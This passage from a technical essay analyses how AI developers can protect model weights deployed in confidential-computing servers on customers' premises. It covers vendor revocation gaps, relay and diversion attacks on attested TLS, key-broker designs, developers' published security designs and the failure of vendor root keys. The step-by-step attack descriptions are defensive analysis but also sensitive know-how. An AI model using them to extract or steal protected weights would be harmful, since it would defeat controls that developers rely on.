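A vendor may act late or decline to act. AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse, although BadFuse lets the owner of a Milan processor sign reports for any firmware version. The developer can respond without waiting for AMD. It can refuse all Milan processors, which means asking honest customers to buy new servers, or it can stop sending its newest models to Milan processors.

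The developer also needs less proof than a vendor does. Intel presumably wants evidence before it revokes a PCK certificate, because revocation cuts the machine off from everyone who checks Intel's list. The developer can take server 8 off its own list just because a seal is broken, and the server will still work for everyone else. But if the developer doesn't know about a problem, because a flaw is still under embargo or nobody has noticed a theft, it has no more reason to act than the vendor has.

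A vendor can also fail in the opposite way, by cutting off honest customers. Intel did this by mistake in May 2025, when its collateral required a new BIOS on servers that didn't need one. Nvidia could do it by revoking the manifest certificate of a popular driver. Intel also does it deliberately when a processor reaches the end of its servicing lifetime.

A developer can overrule the vendor more easily on some systems than on others. On AMD servers, the developer sets the minimum version itself. For Intel, it can request an older edition of the collateral while Intel still offers it, or accept an OutOfDate status from certain servers. Nvidia's documented settings allow exceptions only for certificates on hold. A developer could in principle write its own verifier that ignores a revocation, because the signature on the report remains mathematically valid. It would then have to be sure that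 the vendor was wrong, and it couldn't rely on the customer's explanation, because a thief would give the same one.

Every exception also creates a security risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can technically decrypt the model, so an attacker might try to trick or bribe the employee who grants exceptions. The developer can limit this risk by requiring a second person to approve each exception, naming the chips it covers, and setting an end date.

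Theft of the model is worse for the developer than an outage, because an outage ends once someone corrects the policy and theft can't be undone. The developer therefore has a reason to refuse access when in doubt. But refusal can seriously harm a customer that uses the model for urgent work, such as a hospital, and that customer may have done nothing wrong. The developer could let such customers keep an older, less valuable model under a laxer policy, so that a mistake by the vendor leaves them with a worse service instead of none.

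### A valid report from the wrong machine

Research that became widely known in July 2026 showed that the broker can be wrong about which machine it is talking to, even if the hardware is sound. The broker sends the decryption key over a connection protected by TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. Attested TLS combines this connection with an attestation report, so that one side can check that it is talking to genuine protected software.

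In a relay attack, the report comes from a different machine than the one connected to the broker. An attacker's ordinary computer connects to the broker, receives the nonce, and passes it to a genuine confidential VM elsewhere. It then collects the VM's report and forwards it to the broker. The report is genuine and fresh and has the right measurements, so the broker sends the secret to the attacker's computer. Sardar (2026) gives a decryption key as an example of such a secret in slides for a meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body.

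In a diversion attack, which is simpler, two servers run the same software with identical measurements, and the attacker redirects the connection to the wrong one. In the running example, the administrator could send a connection meant for an inspected server to server 8. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on two protocols, one of them Intel's RA-TLS.

*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) examines designs that send the attestation report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange when the two sides agree on keys. Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. Each put one or more values into the report, such as the client's nonce, the server's public key, or a value derived early in the handshake, and all seven allowed relay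 attacks.

TLS first produces a shared secret, then a key for the rest of the handshake, and finally the key that encrypts the application's data. Because the VM creates its report before that last key exists, none of the seven designs ties the report to it. Three tie the report to the shared secret, and a new method that Sardar proposes also ties it to the handshake key, but still not to the application key. Sardar therefore recommends attestation after the handshake.

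Trail of Bits found that Meta's attestation reports contained no fresh value from the client, so an attacker who compromised a TEE once could have reused its report indefinitely. Meta added the client's TLS nonce to every report, which stops this reuse. But this is one of seven methods that Sardar found vulnerable to relaying, because an attacker can pass on a fresh nonce. Trail of Bits also recommends tying reports to the whole TLS handshake, using a proposed standard that performs attestation after the handshake.

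Sardar first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and in March 2026 it was assigned CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group archived its vulnerable sample code, one proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors, and the confidential-computing software company Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also reports doubts at Germany's federal office for information security about whether the technology can deliver digital sovereignty.

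Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but is right that the hardware and the signed reports are intact and that only the link between the reports and the connection fails. Sardar calls attested TLS one of the weakest parts of the field, partly because its severity score is higher than those of the hardware attacks in a comparison table. That comparison is weak evidence, since the table includes TEE.fail, which has no score because the vendors regard physical attacks as out of scope.

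The attack's effect on a key broker depends on how the broker delivers the key. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the VM generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report, and the broker uses that public key to encrypt the decryption key. An attacker who relays this report receives a message he can't open without the VM's private key, and a customer who can read that private key from the memory bus could read the decryption key the same way. A broker that relies only on the TLS connection lacks this protection.

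Van Lare similarly proposes attesting each machine first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the private connection from that secret. But if all eight servers share one secret, whoever steals it from server 8 can pose as the other seven. Giving each server its own secret avoids this. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), a post co-written by a Google Cloud employee, also focuses on the private key behind the attested connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the state of the current connection and works with unmodified programs.

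A chip allow-list helps against diversion if the broker also checks that the report came from the particular listed chip it expected. The list alone does not stop a relay, because the relayed report comes from a listed chip. Sakurai argues that, for well-built protocols, a relay requires a key that only a physical attack can extract, so proof that a trustworthy organisation manages the machine also prevents relays. This argument fails in the running example because the suspect manages the machine.

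A recovery by Intel or AMD will not reveal a vulnerable TLS design. A server with this flaw keeps its UpToDate status because its firmware has no fault. The developer has to fix the protocol in its VM image and its broker, then remove the old image from the broker's policy.

### What AI developers have published

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs comes closest to the running example. It names deployment on a customer's premises as a use of confidential computing and assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class hardware flaws, physical attacks and forged attestation signatures as "systemic" risks, which come with the components the developer buys. They add that some of these risks may fall outside the threat model. They advise watching for published flaws and installing patches promptly, but don't describe what to do with a machine after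 someone steals its key. The paper appeared in June 2025, four months before TEE.fail.

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommends stricter protection for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five security levels for model weights. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed groups, RAND calls for a TEE that is protected against physical attacks and that generates and stores the decryption key. For the highest level, it also recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights. After the interposer attacks, current Intel and AMD servers can hardly meet the requirement for physical protection on their own. A developer who follows RAND's recommendations would have to add guards and inspections, or keep such models off customers' premises.

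A developer can decline to ship a model, in which case it doesn't depend on anyone's revocation list. OpenAI has left this option open. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes that GPUs prove their identity cryptographically and that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, as an additional layer of defence in case an attacker takes over the host or its storage. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* lists this proposal as one of six measures. In a later document on its programme for governments, OpenAI states that nobody will gain access without its direct approval, and that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

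Other developers have published designs that protect the user's data, not the model's weights. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that keeps prompts secret from Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere trusts the processor and GPU hardware and relies on Intel's Trust Authority to verify it, so Intel can end up verifying reports from its own chips. The paper lists side channels and attacks that need deep physical access as remaining risks, and notes that some firmware is closed-source. Users can confirm this firmware's version and that it is genuine, but they can't examine its source code.

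Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* adopts a definition under which a TEE keeps out "anyone else with physical access to the hardware", which is more than the hardware can do. Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), therefore assumes that Meta insiders can touch the machines and attack them persistently. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones. The audit also led to the allow-list of processors, which in effect makes up for what the TEE does not provide. Meta could do this because it runs its own data centres. A developer whose model runs in a customer's building would need that customer's cooperation.

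### If a vendor's root fails

Every check in this process ends at a root certificate that the verifier already holds. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that certificate could fail if someone stole its private key, or if mathematicians or a quantum computer broke its signature algorithm. An attacker could then issue certificates for chips that do not exist.

Revocation would also fail as soon as an attacker could forge the signature of Intel's root. The root signs the list that can revoke its intermediate authorities, so the attacker could sign a newer, empty list. The root could not credibly revoke itself either. Everyone who runs a verifier would have to replace the old root certificate with a new one obtained through a channel that doesn't rely on the old root, and the broker should release no keys until then.

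The damage from a stolen root key would differ between vendors. Intel uses one root for all its SGX and TDX machines. AMD has separate roots for most processor lines, so a thief with the Milan root key could not fake a Turin chip. Nvidia's verifier uses one root for GPUs and another for manifests. An attacker with only the manifest root key could make altered firmware look approved but could not fake a GPU. A broken algorithm would affect every root that uses it.

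An intermediate authority is easier to replace, provided that verifiers learn it has been revoked. The sample root revocation list in Intel's setup guide was issued on April 3, 2023, contains no revoked certificates, and has its next update due on April 2, 2024. A verifier that stored such a list could keep trusting a revoked authority for almost a year, although the same guide gives the current lifetime of collateral as 30 days.

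That sample list carries an ECDSA (elliptic-curve) signature that uses the SHA-256 hash function. AMD signs its SEV-SNP certificates with 4,096-bit RSA keys, while its chips sign attestation reports with ECDSA on a 384-bit curve. Nvidia's GPUs also use 384-bit ECDSA. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge all of these signatures. Intel's setup guide and recovery guidance give no date for replacing its root, and it is unclear whether AMD or Nvidia has set one.

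Some existing machines might not be able to switch to another kind of signature. Intel's quoting enclave is software, so Intel could in principle update it to make the switch. An Nvidia GPU's identity key is stored in its fuses, and no update can change the key's type.

A forged signature threatens only keys the broker hasn't released yet, because it can't reveal the contents of earlier messages. Broken encryption would be worse because it could expose messages that an attacker had already recorded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can store encrypted weights for years until a way to decrypt them appears. In the running example, the customer already has the encrypted file and can record the message that delivers the key, so the developer has reason to switch key delivery to quantum-resistant encryption before anyone replaces the signatures.

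The developer can also prepare for a stolen root key by recording the public key of each server's PCK or VCEK while it still trusts the vendor's root, and having the broker accept only those keys. A list of chip numbers would not help, since the forger could write a listed number into a false certificate. Sakurai decided against tying endorsements to PCKs or VCEKs because they change with every TCB update. AMD's service issues certificates for future firmware versions, so the developer could collect those for the eight servers in advance. Intel issues PCK certificates only for existing TCB levels, so the developer would have to record the new keys after the next recovery, when it might no longer have a trusted root to confirm them.
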